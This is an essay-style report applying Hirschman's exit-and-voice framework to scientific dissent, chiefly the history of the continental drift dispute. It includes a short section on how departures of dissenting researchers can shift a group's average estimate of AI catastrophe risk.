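# Exit and voice among dissenters in consensus-heavy sciences, and what they suggest for disputes over AI catastrophe estimates

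## What can a scientist do who thinks the field is wrong?

A scientific dissenter is someone with relevant expertise who rejects a claim that most of a field accepts. Some geologists in the first half of the twentieth century dissented by arguing that continents move. Some physicists have dissented over string theory, the attempt to describe all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings. Other researchers have rejected the majority view on how strongly carbon dioxide warms the Earth, or on which foods cause heart disease. Some, but not all, of these dissenters turned out to be right. A similar but newer dispute is over how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale.

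Dissenters in any field have to decide whether to stay or leave. The usual vocabulary for that decision comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He wrote about customers, party members and citizens, so his scheme has to be changed somewhat to fit scientists.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The book grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which Hirschman came across while studying World Bank projects. Trucks were taking business from the trains, even for peanuts, a bulky crop that had to travel some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. Rail should have won easily over that distance, and competition should have forced the railway's managers to improve, yet the service stayed bad. Hirschman argued that the managers could count on the treasury to cover their losses, so a lost customer hurt them little. The shippers who switched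 to trucks were also the people who would otherwise have made the most trouble, because without trucks they would have had to complain until somebody fixed the trains.

Hirschman himself had missed a warning in Nigeria. The historian Jeremy Adelman recounts in *Listen Closely* that Hirschman's notes from 1966 were full of complaints from farmers about freight rates and from merchants about tax collectors, but these barely affected his hopeful analysis. Civil war broke out soon after. Hirschman wrote *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* partly to work out how complaints come to matter.

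In Hirschman's scheme, exit means leaving, as when a researcher quits a field, an employer or a research program over a disagreement. Voice means staying and trying to change things by argument, evidence or protest. Loyalty is attachment to the group, which delays exit and can make voice more likely. Adelman considers loyalty the weakest of the three ideas, and the political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that Hirschman used it to explain whatever the other two could not. More usefully, Barry objected that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, so a person can leave quietly, leave and protest, stay and protest, or stay and keep quiet.

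The Nigerian case suggests that easy exit weakens voice, because the people who care most leave first. Emigration from rural Italy provides some further evidence. Hirschman's 1974 article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which reuses his book's title, cited J. S. MacDonald's study of the decade before the First World War. Areas with little emigration had a higher socialist vote and more militant labor than areas with a lot of it. MacDonald attributed the difference to land tenure and the organization of farming, so the pattern fits the idea but doesn't prove that emigration weakened voice.

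But the option of leaving can also make people listen. James Steuart, an eighteenth-century Scottish economist, noticed that rulers treated bankers better once bankers could move their money abroad. A ruler who ignored a banker's complaint then risked losing the money. Such a threat works only if the person making it can leave without losing too much and the other side needs that person to stay. In 2017 the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder built a formal model on this logic and concluded that voice has power only where exit is possible.

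That conclusion looks too strong. People who have nowhere to go sometimes organize hardest. Hirschman's example was the activists on the outer wings of the two big American parties, who had no other party to join but still got Barry Goldwater nominated in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. Departures also don't always weaken the people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) re-examined the events of 1989, when East Germans fled west in large numbers while the demonstrations at home kept growing. He had earlier treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in this case the two together brought the regime down.

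Exit and voice also differ in how much they reveal about the problem, which matters a good deal for research. When parents take a child out of a day-care center without explanation, the staff don't learn what went wrong. If unhappy parents circulate among equally poor centers, each center gains as many children as it loses, and no manager notices a problem. A parent who stays and complains can describe the fault. Hirschman used day care to argue that voice is most useful where the provider and the customer are both unsure what good service would look like, and research on an unsolved problem fits that description fairly well.

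He also came to doubt that voice is always a burden on the person who uses it. The American campus protests of 1970 persuaded him that people can find taking part rewarding in itself, especially when they think the public interest is at stake. He wrote that customers will switch brands if a food tastes bad but will speak up if it is a health hazard. By the same reasoning, a scientist who fears for public safety should be readier to argue than one who finds a theory ugly. But someone who finds the fight rewarding may continue it even after the evidence favors the other side.

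### A field with no owner

Nigerian shippers could, in principle, complain to the railway's managers or to the ministry above them, but a physicist who thinks physics has taken a wrong turn has no equivalent authority to complain to. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) described scientific authority as mutual, established "between scientists, not above them". Each scientist can judge a small area and the areas next to it, and these areas overlap to cover all of science. No one holds the whole of the resulting opinion, yet it determines who gets university posts, which papers journals print, which textbooks succeed and where grants go.

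A dissenter therefore has to complain to the people whose view is in dispute, one referee and one hiring committee at a time. Exit loses much of its force too. When a customer leaves, a firm's sales fall, but when a researcher leaves a field, another candidate takes the post, and colleagues may never learn the reason. A threat to resign can move an employer that would struggle to find a replacement. It can hardly move a discipline. (A company that does AI research is an employer of the ordinary kind, with owners and managers, so Hirschman's original scheme applies there almost unchanged.)

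Polanyi thought this arrangement left some room for new ideas, because scientists judge a contribution by its originality, which favors dissent, as well as by its plausibility and scientific value, which favor conformity. He gave an example in which plausibility outweighed originality. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire seemed to pass on energies of up to a hundred electron volts. Polanyi thought this result, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault in the experiment, but they did not believe it and saw no point in repeating it. They apparently lost nothing by ignoring it. Polanyi accepted that a field with such habits will sometimes suppress good work, but he held that the alternative, journals full of trash and posts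 handed out by politicians and businessmen, is worse. He may well be right, but one case in which scientists were justified in dismissing a result does not show how often such dismissals are justified.

Arguing inside a field is slow, and most scientists who leave do so silently. Dissenters have therefore often set up rival research programs, an option Hirschman's customers seldom had. The founders give up the field's money or buildings, and sometimes its journals, but keep working on its question. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, a 2005 article by the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, treats organized movements of this sort as central mechanisms of intellectual change.

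Polanyi compared scientists to helpers working on one giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of each other, so that every piece one of them fits opens a next step for the rest. If they divided the pieces and worked in separate rooms, they would get almost nowhere. By that analogy, scientists in a rival program are still exercising voice if they publish where the majority will read them and respond to the majority's results. If they write only for one another, they have in effect left the field.

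Public health offers some recent cases of people who left an institution and kept working on its problem. In their editorial *Accountability, Resistance, and Dissent in Public Health*, Amon and Williams (2026) apply Hirschman's terms to Jonathan Mann, who directed the World Health Organization's program on AIDS. Mann left after clashing with the organization's director-general, continued to criticize his profession from outside, and became the first editor of a journal on health and human rights. Amon and Williams also describe a network of more than 750 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency who now volunteer their expertise on environmental policy. These volunteers oppose the agency's political leadership but don't dispute the views of most scientists, so they are not dissenters in the sense used here. They do show that people who leave can keep speaking out if someone organizes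 them. Amon and Williams also say bluntly that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost decades of experience when senior officials resigned in August 2025.

### When dissent is productive

Dissent is productive when it leads to new evidence, a corrected error or a better-tested consensus. For a field deciding which kinds of dissent to tolerate or fund, this is a better measure than whether the dissenters were right, because nobody knows who is right while the dispute is going on.

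On this definition, a mistaken dissenter can help a field. Rayleigh's anomaly led to almost nothing. But if a laboratory had repeated his experiment and found what caused the strange energies, physicists would have learned about a source of error in a type of measurement they relied on, even though Rayleigh was wrong.

A dissenter can be right and still fail, at least for a time. In the 1850s, when most physicians blamed cholera on foul air, John Snow argued that water spread it. The 1854 removal of the Broad Street pump handle in London, to stop an outbreak, is a standard story in public health. Amon and Williams point out a less familiar part of it, which is that politicians ordered the handle put back and epidemics kept returning. Snow's evidence was eventually accepted.

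That is one weakness of judging by results. Another is that a field might have run the decisive test without a dissenter to provoke it, and it is rarely possible to find out. Any judgment of dissent should also count its harms, such as the years other scientists spend answering a bad argument.

### Catastrophe estimates and who stays to give them

A catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The number depends on the period it covers, what counts as comparable, and whether it assumes that companies go on to build much more powerful systems. Two people may therefore both answer 10% while disagreeing about nearly everything, or answer 2% and 20% only because they had different periods in mind.

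A dissenter may think an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is too high or too low. If most members of a group say 10%, someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 90% are both dissenters. The first may think the group is too complacent about alarming the public for nothing, and the second may think it is too complacent about failing to prevent a disaster. These estimates are harder to check than most scientific claims. If no catastrophe comes, that doesn't refute a forecaster who said 5%, and if one does come, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts. The two sides would need a shared test, meaning a measurement or experiment that both accept as bearing on their dispute, and it would have to concern something short of the catastrophe itself.

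A group's average estimate depends heavily on who belongs to the group when no test can bring its members closer to agreement. Suppose that, of ten researchers, two put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, three at 5%, three at 20% and two at 50%, which gives a mean of 17.7%. If both of the 1% researchers leave, perhaps because they think they are wasting their careers on a remote danger, and one of the 5% researchers leaves with them, the mean rises to 24.3% even though nobody has changed their mind.

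This shift is known as evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. Departures can lead to more departures. The two remaining 5% researchers were 12.7 points below the average and are now 19.3 points below it, with fewer allies at meetings. If they leave too, the mean reaches 32%. The same arithmetic applies in the other direction, as the last row shows.

| Who has left | Estimates that remain (%) | Mean | Median |
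|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 20, 20, 20, 50, 50 | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| Both at 1%, one at 5% | 5, 5, 20, 20, 20, 50, 50 | 24.3% | 20% |
| Everyone at 1% or 5% | 20, 20, 20, 50, 50 | 32% | 20% |
| Both at 50%, one at 20% | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 20, 20 | 8.1% | 5% |

An outsider who surveyed the group before and after the first departures would see average concern rise by more than a third, and might well mistake that for a response to new evidence. The group also loses the members most likely to find flaws in its arguments, which is the Nigerian problem again. The example shows only that an average can move a long way without anyone being persuaded. Whether real groups of researchers behave like this is an empirical question, which formal models of dissent partly address.

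### Why these four fields

Geology, string theory, climate science and nutrition science have all had a strong majority view and dissenters with real credentials, but their disputes have turned out differently. Observation settled the dispute over continental drift, and the dissenters had been right about the main point. A comparison based on that case alone would make every scientist who meets resistance seem right, so it should also include fields where the majority view held up better or the question is still open.

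This report includes string theory because it still lacks a decisive test. Its critics and defenders have had to argue instead about its promise, its elegance and the fair division of jobs.

Governments base energy laws and dietary advice on the conclusions of climate and nutrition researchers, so a dissenter in either field can find money, allies and enemies well outside the university. Colleagues may then start to judge an argument by who is likely to use it. The two fields differ in how dissenters can test their claims. A nutrition researcher can put people on different diets and compare them, though it is hard to keep them on those diets for years. A climate scientist has only one planet to study and has to work from its records and from models.

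Disputes over AI catastrophe share something with each of the last three cases. Nobody has a test that would settle the main question, as with string theory. There is only one world to observe, as with climate, and policy depends on the answer. These disputes are less like the one over continental drift, whose dissenters could wait several decades for the evidence because nothing terrible would happen if geologists stayed wrong in the meantime.

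## How did supporters of continental drift last until the evidence came in?

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, the movement of continents over geological time, in 1912. Most American geologists had dismissed it by the early 1930s. In the 1960s the profession came to accept it within a few years as part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large rigid plates that move a few centimeters a year. In the three decades between, geologists who believed in drift could expect little help from the leading American departments and journals. The best-known believers still stayed in geology. Most had secure posts far from those departments, where they kept teaching, publishing and collecting rocks.

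### Wegener's claim

Many nineteenth-century geologists thought that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled and that mountains were its wrinkles. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple. To explain why India, Africa and South America have fossils in common, he proposed that they had once been a single continent, parts of which had since collapsed to form ocean floor.

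In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes how, early in the twentieth century, evidence undermined the theory of a cooling, shrinking Earth. Folded rock in the Alps and the Appalachians implied hundreds of miles of squeezing, far more than cooling could produce. Physicists found that radioactive minerals heat the Earth from inside. Gravity surveys showed that mountains and continents float on denser material (isostasy), so a continent can't sink to become ocean floor.

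The fossils suggested that the continents had once touched, while the gravity surveys suggested that no land between them could have disappeared. Wegener explained both by proposing that the continents had moved sideways. In his account, they formed one supercontinent, Pangea, in the Carboniferous, about 300 million years ago, and it began to break up in the Cretaceous.

His evidence came from several sciences. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, lists the matching coastlines, the related plants and animals on separate continents, and the rock formations that seem to continue across an ocean. Wegener also pointed to traces of ancient climates in the wrong places, and to surveys that appeared to show Greenland moving west. (The surveys were much too rough to detect the real movement.)

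People had noticed the fit of the coasts long before Wegener. The geographer Abraham Ortelius wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa, and Antonio Snider-Pellegrini drew maps of the continents before and after the split in 1858. A modern scholar also named Pellegrini concludes that two habits of thought, one favoring fixed continents and the other moving ones, had competed for centuries, and that historians give evidence too much credit for ending the contest. That seems to give Wegener too little credit, because unlike Ortelius, he had a reason why the main rival explanation of the fossils could not work.

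### The American rejection

The usual textbook explanation, that geologists rejected Wegener because he couldn't name a force strong enough to move a continent, is partly right. In the 1920s Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist highly regarded for his mathematics, declared drift physically impossible. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley wondered in *The Zebra Pattern* whether that verdict was still intimidating senior scientists forty years later. Ted Irving, who did as much as anyone to prove that continents move, told Burgess (2018), in *Down to Earth With*, that Wegener had been unwise to suggest mechanisms at all, because critics quickly disproved them and used the failure to discredit everything else.

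Oreskes says the textbook story is false. Scientists on both sides of the Atlantic proposed mechanisms and argued about them in detail. They knew that Scandinavia was still rising after its ice sheet melted, so the material under a continent must be able to flow, at least when the load on it changed. Harvard professor Reginald Daly suggested that continents could crack and slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat built up until this layer partly melted, and that weak forces could then move the continents until it solidified again.

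Arthur Holmes in Britain had the proposal closest to the modern view. He argued that radioactive heat drives slow convection currents in the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust. Hot material rises under the mid-ocean ridges, spreads sideways, carrying the continents along, and sinks at the ocean deeps. Critics objected that earthquake waves pass through the mantle as if it were solid. Holmes replied that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a stress that lasts millions of years. Many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift, but the Americans continued to reject drift.

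Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, traced the hostility to American standards of good practice. Geologists in the United States prized the method of multiple working hypotheses, in which a researcher collects observations and weighs several explanations before favoring one. To them, Wegener seemed to have started with his theory and then looked for support. His theory also clashed with a model of isostasy that had worked very well for American surveyors. The model explained high ground by differences in the density of the crust, whereas colliding continents would produce differences in its thickness. Drift also undermined the rule that geologists should interpret the past by the present. If continents had moved between climate zones, an animal's modern habitat was a poor guide to where its fossil relatives had lived.

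Oreskes's account fits the fact that Americans were much more hostile to drift than Europeans were, which the textbook story leaves unexplained. The lack of a mechanism can't account for the difference, because the physics was the same in both places. Her account is less helpful in explaining why many geologists elsewhere also stayed unconvinced. Jeffreys's calculations probably mattered more to them.

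Other writers put more weight on a few powerful individuals. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, blames a handful of "mandarins" who ignored foreign opinion. Historians often say American opinion turned against drift at a symposium that the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held in New York in 1926, but Newman argues that Americans had already discussed drift at length by then. He thinks the meeting mattered much less than the volume published two years later, which only purported to contain the papers given there. He dates the final blow to 1932, when Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert published coordinated articles in the bulletin of the Geological Society of America.

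To explain the fossils without moving the continents, Willis and Schuchert proposed that animals had once walked between them on narrow strips of land, like the Isthmus of Panama, that had later sunk. Oreskes points out that nobody had any evidence for these links apart from the fossils they were supposed to explain. American geologists accepted them anyway, which suggests they did not hold every theory to the standard they had applied to Wegener's.

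Schuchert also had influence through textbooks and as an editor. Krill (2009), in *Not Getting the Drift*, describes a textbook series that Schuchert began in 1915 and his co-authors continued into the 1960s. According to Krill, the co-authors came to see that drift would solve several of their problems but guarded against it in print, and Schuchert, as an editor, declined to publish Holmes's idea about convection in 1927. Krill gives his book away without a scientific publisher and plainly wants to vindicate Wegener, so his claim of a concerted effort to block the theory deserves some caution. Still, American students learned from the textbooks for half a century. A few people held much of the authority in American geology between the wars, although Polanyi described scientific authority as something that no one holds as a whole.

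### Teaching drift outside the United States

Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, published a comparison of the rocks of South Africa and South America in 1927, and Schuchert reviewed it critically the next year. Oreskes says that du Toit's larger synthesis, *Our Wandering Continents* (1937), had little impact in North America. But when Irving was an undergraduate at Cambridge in the late 1940s, the geology reading list included both that book and a translation of Wegener's.

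Du Toit was fairly typical of drift's supporters. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, notes that people who chose drift tended to have worked in the Southern Hemisphere or to need sideways movement to explain mountains. Holmes had done fieldwork in the Southern Hemisphere, and a lecture on mountain-building by A. J. Bull, the president of the Geological Society of London, had impressed him. He also needed a way for the Earth to lose the heat implied by his studies of radioactivity, and moving continents provided one. Solomon thinks he gave his own scientific concerns more weight than an impartial judge would have.

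Holmes's most useful contribution to the cause may have been his textbook, *Principles of Physical Geology* (1944), which ended with a chapter on drift and convection. It became the standard English-language text outside the United States, and the British geologists who later did much of the work on plate tectonics studied it as students. American students reading Schuchert and British students reading Holmes thus formed opposite expectations about drift before most of them had seen any evidence.

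Samuel Warren Carey, in Tasmania, was one of the teachers who adopted Holmes's book. He had learned about drift as a student in Sydney, where his professor, Leo Cotton, taught it as a logical answer to many problems of Southern Hemisphere geology. Carey then spent most of eight years mapping New Guinea for oil companies, often weeks from the nearest colleague. Quilty and Banks, in *Samuel Warren Carey 1911-2002*, report his claim that he left some ideas out of his doctoral thesis because certain examiners would have opposed them. The thesis passed in 1939, and Holmes was one of the examiners.

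In 1946 the University of Tasmania made Carey the first professor of a new geology department. He could design the courses, hire the staff and choose the books, and he taught moving continents from the start. He expected students to attack what he told them, a principle he phrased as "disbelieve if you can". Up to 60% of his first-year students went on to a second year of geology, when most departments kept 20% to 30%.

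Even in Tasmania, Carey still had to satisfy referees. According to Le Grand's *Carey, Samuel Warren*, Carey sent an Australian journal a paper in 1954 arguing that large movements of the crust had bent once-straight mountain belts. All three referees were professors who openly opposed drift, and their comments were hostile. Carey swore never to submit to that journal again and published the paper in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society of Tasmania*, where supporters of drift soon found it and cited it widely. In 1956 he held a symposium on drift in Hobart and invited both opponents and supporters. By the time the papers came out in 1958, several of the opponents had softened their views.

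Distance from American departments helped keep the idea alive, because people like Carey and Holmes could teach it without an American editor's approval, but its effect is easy to overstate. Daly defended drift as a Harvard professor, though he persuaded few of his colleagues to take it up. Geologists in South Africa and Australia also worked among the rocks that made the best case for drift, so some of their sympathy came from what they had seen, regardless of American attitudes. A permanent job, some students and a place to publish probably helped supporters more than distance did.

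None of this settled whether the continents had moved. Supporters in 1950 still relied mostly on the kinds of evidence Wegener had used, and their opponents had an answer to each.

### What old magnetism can show

The new evidence came from paleomagnetism, the study of magnetism preserved in rocks. When lava cools below a certain temperature (about 675°C for the iron mineral hematite), its iron minerals become magnetized in the direction of the Earth's field, and they can keep that direction for hundreds of millions of years. Iron-bearing grains that settle under water can also preserve the field's direction. In the 1920s, French scientists had used the same effect in ancient pots, which had stood upright in the kiln, to find out where the magnetic pole was when the pots were fired.

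A rock sample gives two angles. The declination is the compass direction in which the old magnetism points, and the inclination is how steeply it dips. Over a few thousand years the Earth's field averages out to something like the field of a bar magnet lined up with the axis on which the planet spins. Such a field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and in between the inclination *I* depends on the latitude *λ* in a simple way:

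tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*

A rock whose magnetism dips at 49° therefore formed at a latitude of about 30°, wherever it is now. The declination gives the direction of the pole, so the two angles together fix the pole's position relative to the rock.

An early Australian result relied on inclination alone. Lilley's *Demonstrating that continents had drifted* describes measurements by John Jaeger, the head of geophysics at the Australian National University in Canberra, on drill cores of dolerite, a rock common in Tasmania that forms when molten rock solidifies underground. Nobody had recorded which way the cores faced, so their declination was unusable, but the drillers had bored straight down, so the inclination could still be measured. The magnetism was nearly vertical, whereas the formula gives a dip of about 61° at Tasmania's present latitude of 42° south. Tasmania and the pole had therefore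 once been much closer together, and either could have moved.

Magnetic measurements from one place can't distinguish between those possibilities. Geophysicists therefore measured rocks of many ages from the same continent and plotted the pole for each age. The resulting line is called an apparent polar wander path, "apparent" because the continent may have moved instead of the pole. Geophysicists could test drift by comparing the paths from different continents.

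| What has moved | What the paths should look like |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every continent puts the pole near its present position at every age |
| The pole, or the whole crust as one piece | The pole wanders, but every continent gives the same path |
| The continents, relative to one another | Continents give different paths, which come together toward the present |

The reasoning behind the last row is that the Earth has only one north magnetic pole at a time. If rocks of the same age in Europe and Australia put it in two places, and both measurements are sound, then Europe and Australia can't have been where they are now relative to each other. Sliding the continents back together should make the paths coincide. (A single pole doesn't give a continent's longitude, because the field of a bar magnet is the same all the way around its axis.)

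In the early 1950s, there was serious doubt about whether both measurements were sound. Morley, then a graduate student in Toronto, found that banging some of his samples on a table could change the direction of their magnetism by up to 90°. John Graham, an American, later showed him how to remove the unstable part of the magnetism by exposing a sample to an alternating field that fades to zero. Many rocks also turned out to be magnetized exactly backward. The British group's leader, Keith Runcorn, thought that the Earth's whole field had reversed, while Graham and others thought that certain minerals had reversed themselves. The argument lasted about fifteen years, until the evidence proved Runcorn right.

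### Running the test in Britain and Australia

In the late 1940s, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Patrick Blackett built the extremely sensitive magnetometer that later made the test practical. He built it to check the idea that rotating bodies produce magnetic fields, and the idea failed. In 1951 Irving showed that the device was well suited to measuring rocks. He had just finished a geology degree at Cambridge with disappointing results. He got his job because Runcorn, a physicist, had complained over drinks to a rugby teammate that he couldn't find a geologist to collect samples, and the teammate knew Irving.

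Runcorn wanted to study the history of the Earth's magnetic field, not to prove Wegener right. Irving had read the books on the Cambridge list, and Frankel (2014), in *Ted Irving's early contributions to paleomagnetism*, credits him with rediscovering in 1951 that the method could test drift. Irving asked the geological survey of India for samples, since Wegener's theory moved India farther in latitude than any other continent. He had samples from only seven localities, but they indicated that India had traveled about 6,000 kilometers north.

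Another of Runcorn's students, Ken Creer, plotted the first polar wander path in 1954, using rocks from Britain. Creer and Irving recall in *Testing Continental Drift* (2013) that it rested on only nine poles, though later measurements confirmed it. One path could not show drift, and Runcorn at first preferred to think that the pole had moved. In his history of the controversy, Frankel dates Runcorn's shift to believing in moving continents to 1955 and 1956. The group therefore did its early work on the test under a leader who did not yet believe in drift. Blackett had a second group in London, and Oreskes credits the two groups with reviving the subject.

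Cambridge failed Irving's doctoral thesis in 1954, and accounts differ on why. The Geological Society's *Edward Irving 1927 2014* mentions a conflict between Runcorn and the internal examiner, who was head of the department. It also suggests that the external examiner may have resented a newcomer for finding a large gap in a sequence of rocks that the examiner considered his own territory. Irving thought that the examiners did not know the subject and that he had written too little about other people's work. This evidence does not support the claim that Cambridge failed him for believing in drift. A leading journal later published his results almost word for word.

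By then Irving had a research post in Canberra. He told Burgess that he had put the thesis together quickly and caught the first boat, because he knew how to test drift and was afraid somebody else would do it first. Jaeger, his new boss, was unbothered by the failure. Davis (2005), in *Biography of Edward Irving*, reports that Jaeger talked about his own disappointments over a beer and then let Irving get on with his work. The department was new, Carey had been a visiting reader there, and geologists from all over Australia supplied samples with their original orientation marked.

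Irving and his student Ron Green worked out a polar path for Australia that differed greatly from the paths for Britain and North America. The magnetism put Australia at high latitudes in the Permian period, which fit separate evidence that Permian rocks there contain beds left by glaciers. The American *Journal of Geophysical Research* rejected the paper, according to the Australian Society of Exploration Geophysicists (ASEG, 2020). It appeared in 1958 in the first issue of a new British journal.

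Some readers, including the Cambridge geophysicist Edward Bullard, thought the Australian path proved drift. Most did not, and Frankel's history has a chapter on the reaction against the paleomagnetic case between 1958 and 1962. The doubters had some reason. Morley remembers that the method seemed to work for younger rocks but not for older ones, and that the confusion grew as more data came in. Paleomagnetism greatly improved the debate by giving both sides a measurement to argue about instead of isthmuses that nobody had seen, but they had not yet agreed to trust it.

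### Stripes on the sea floor

The evidence that persuaded nearly everyone came from the oceans, and much of it existed because navies wanted to detect submarines. Engineers developed an airborne magnetometer for this purpose during the Second World War. Prospectors then used it to look for ore, and in the 1950s Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff towed one behind a ship in the northeastern Pacific. Their map, published in 1961, showed parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, some at least 600 miles long. Mason and Raff admitted that they could not explain the stripes.

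Around the same time, two Americans, Harry Hess and Robert Dietz, revived Holmes's idea in a new form. They suggested that molten rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges, hardens into new sea floor and moves away on both sides, while old sea floor sinks back into the mantle at the deep trenches. Dietz called this sea-floor spreading.

Morley had spent years making magnetic maps for the Geological Survey of Canada and had already decided that the Earth's field reverses. When he read Dietz, he saw how the ideas fitted together. New rock at a ridge is magnetized in the direction of the field at the time, then moves away as more rock takes its place. If the field then reverses, the next strip of sea floor is magnetized the opposite way, so repeated reversals would produce stripes parallel to the ridge. A pair of stripes was about 35 kilometers wide, and Morley reckoned that two reversals took about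 a million years, so he estimated that the floor was moving at roughly 3.5 centimeters a year. That is within the range geologists now give for the plates.

Morley sent this to *Nature* in February 1963, and two months later the journal told him it had no room. He then tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which took until late August to reject it, with a referee's comment that the idea was "most appropriate over martinis". Meanwhile, he had presented it to about 40 geologists and geophysicists in Quebec, none of whom asked a question, and had tried to explain it to Runcorn, who wasn't listening. On September 7 *Nature* published essentially the same idea by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge. Morley could no longer publish without looking like a plagiarist, and he soon moved into satellite mapping.

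Morley blamed the referees, who as experts had a stake in the outcome. He may have been right, although he also conceded that he had explained the idea badly in Quebec. Vine told him years later that the Cambridge paper had also been poorly received at first. The field lost very little by ignoring Morley's idea, since others had it within months, but Morley himself left the field.

By 1966 researchers had found the predicted stripes in magnetic data that the US Office of Naval Research had been paying for since the war. In 1967 and 1968 Daniel McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, independently showed how to describe the crust's motion as rigid pieces turning on a sphere. By the early 1970s most earth scientists accepted plate tectonics.

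Solomon doubts that earth scientists all came to accept drift by weighing the evidence impartially. Specialists in rock magnetism tended to convert first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, specialists in rock layers and finally geologists who worked on the continents, so people generally accepted drift once there was evidence from their own field. Those whose own data seemed to contradict drift, such as Maurice Ewing and several colleagues, resisted longer. Traveling conferences with striking pictures also helped persuade people, as did a wish not to be left behind. But the magnetic stripes had an advantage over the polar paths, because most of the measurements came from surveys that neither side had designed to prove its case, and anyone could check a map for the pattern.

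### The people who never came round

Jeffreys lived until 1989 and never accepted plate tectonics. He thought mantle rocks were too stiff to flow as convection requires, and he had a mathematical theory of how they deform to support this. Part of his earlier opposition had been productive because others could check it. In 1929 he asserted that South America and Africa did not fit together well. Carey tested this with plastic sheets on a wooden hemisphere 75 centimeters across, found a good fit apart from a few small gaps, and published a rebuttal in 1955. Bullard followed with a more objective fit in 1965. But Jeffreys's prestige also seems to have discouraged people from working on drift at all, and after about 1970 most of his colleagues carried on despite his objections.

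Vladimir Beloussov, a leading Soviet geologist, held until his death in 1990 that the crust moves mainly up and down. In 1968 he debated this in print with the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson, himself a convert to drift. Beloussov was an expert on the continents, and he had a point when he complained that the new theory came from studying the oceans and explained the interiors of continents much less well. Geologists later had to work out how continents deform far from plate edges, but they would very likely have done so without him, so his dissent probably deserves little of the credit.

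Carey's case is the strangest, because he had been right. At his own symposium in 1956, he gave up the view he had been teaching, which resembled plate tectonics quite closely, and announced that the Earth was expanding. He had two sensible reasons. He agreed that new sea floor forms at the ridges but no longer believed that old floor disappears into the mantle, so the surface had to be growing. The small gaps in his reconstructions of the continents also closed when he assembled them on a smaller globe. He admitted that he did not know what could make a planet expand, but said the evidence satisfied him anyway.

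Supporters of drift had once said much the same about their own missing mechanism. Kragh (2015), in *Expanding Earth and declining gravity*, finds that a minority of earth scientists took expansion seriously in the 1950s and 1960s, and some of them hoped that gravity had weakened over time and let the planet expand. The two theories fared differently in tests. Two places 5,000 kilometers apart from north to south on one stable continent are separated by 45 degrees of latitude today. On a globe with three-quarters of the present radius, they would have been 60 degrees apart, and old magnetism in the rocks would show the larger difference. Measurements of this kind have put the ancient radius close to today's.

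Carey defended expansion for another four decades. In 1970 he gave a presidential address beside a slowly inflating balloon, which he burst at the end, and in 1979 he helped found a network to promote the theory. Sudiro (2014), in *The Earth expansion theory*, describes how the theory went from a scientific hypothesis to a pseudoscientific belief. Some advocates remain. *An expanding Earth*, a reply to Sudiro, argues that the idea is still very much alive and disputes his use of the magnetic evidence.

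Carey's dissent was productive as long as it drew his opponents into discussion. The Hobart symposium gave the paleomagnetic results a wide audience, even though nearly half of the published volume was Carey's own argument for an expanding Earth. Once geologists had good evidence that old sea floor sinks at the trenches, repeating the case for expansion added little. Whatever protected Carey when he supported drift in the 1940s, ahead of his profession, left him about as independent in the 1980s, when he was wrong.

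### Was the effort well divided?

Solomon thinks that the long disagreement served geology well. The evidence before the 1950s was inconclusive, so clear thinking alone could show only that both theories deserved some work. Geologists took sides for other reasons, such as where they had done fieldwork, whom they admired and what they had studied as students, and this produced what she calls "a fruitful distribution of research effort". Holmes's preference for drift may have been partly a bias, but it led to the textbook that trained the next generation. (Formal models of how a field should divide its labor are a separate matter.)

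She doesn't claim that this happens automatically. Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, set out the conditions in her fuller theory. Influences connected with evidence should favor each theory in proportion to its successes, and other influences, such as ambition or deference, should equally favor every theory that has some success. American geology in the 1930s came nowhere near meeting these conditions. The division of effort looks reasonable only if one counts geologists worldwide, and nobody had planned it.

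The division may not have been good enough to avoid delay, either. A few more sympathetic departments might have started the magnetic test a decade earlier. Scientists were already measuring the magnetism of old pots and lavas in the 1920s, and Frankel's word "rediscovered" implies that someone had thought of the test before Irving. But more believers could hardly have produced the sea-floor maps in 1930, because the ships and the sensitive magnetometers did not yet exist.

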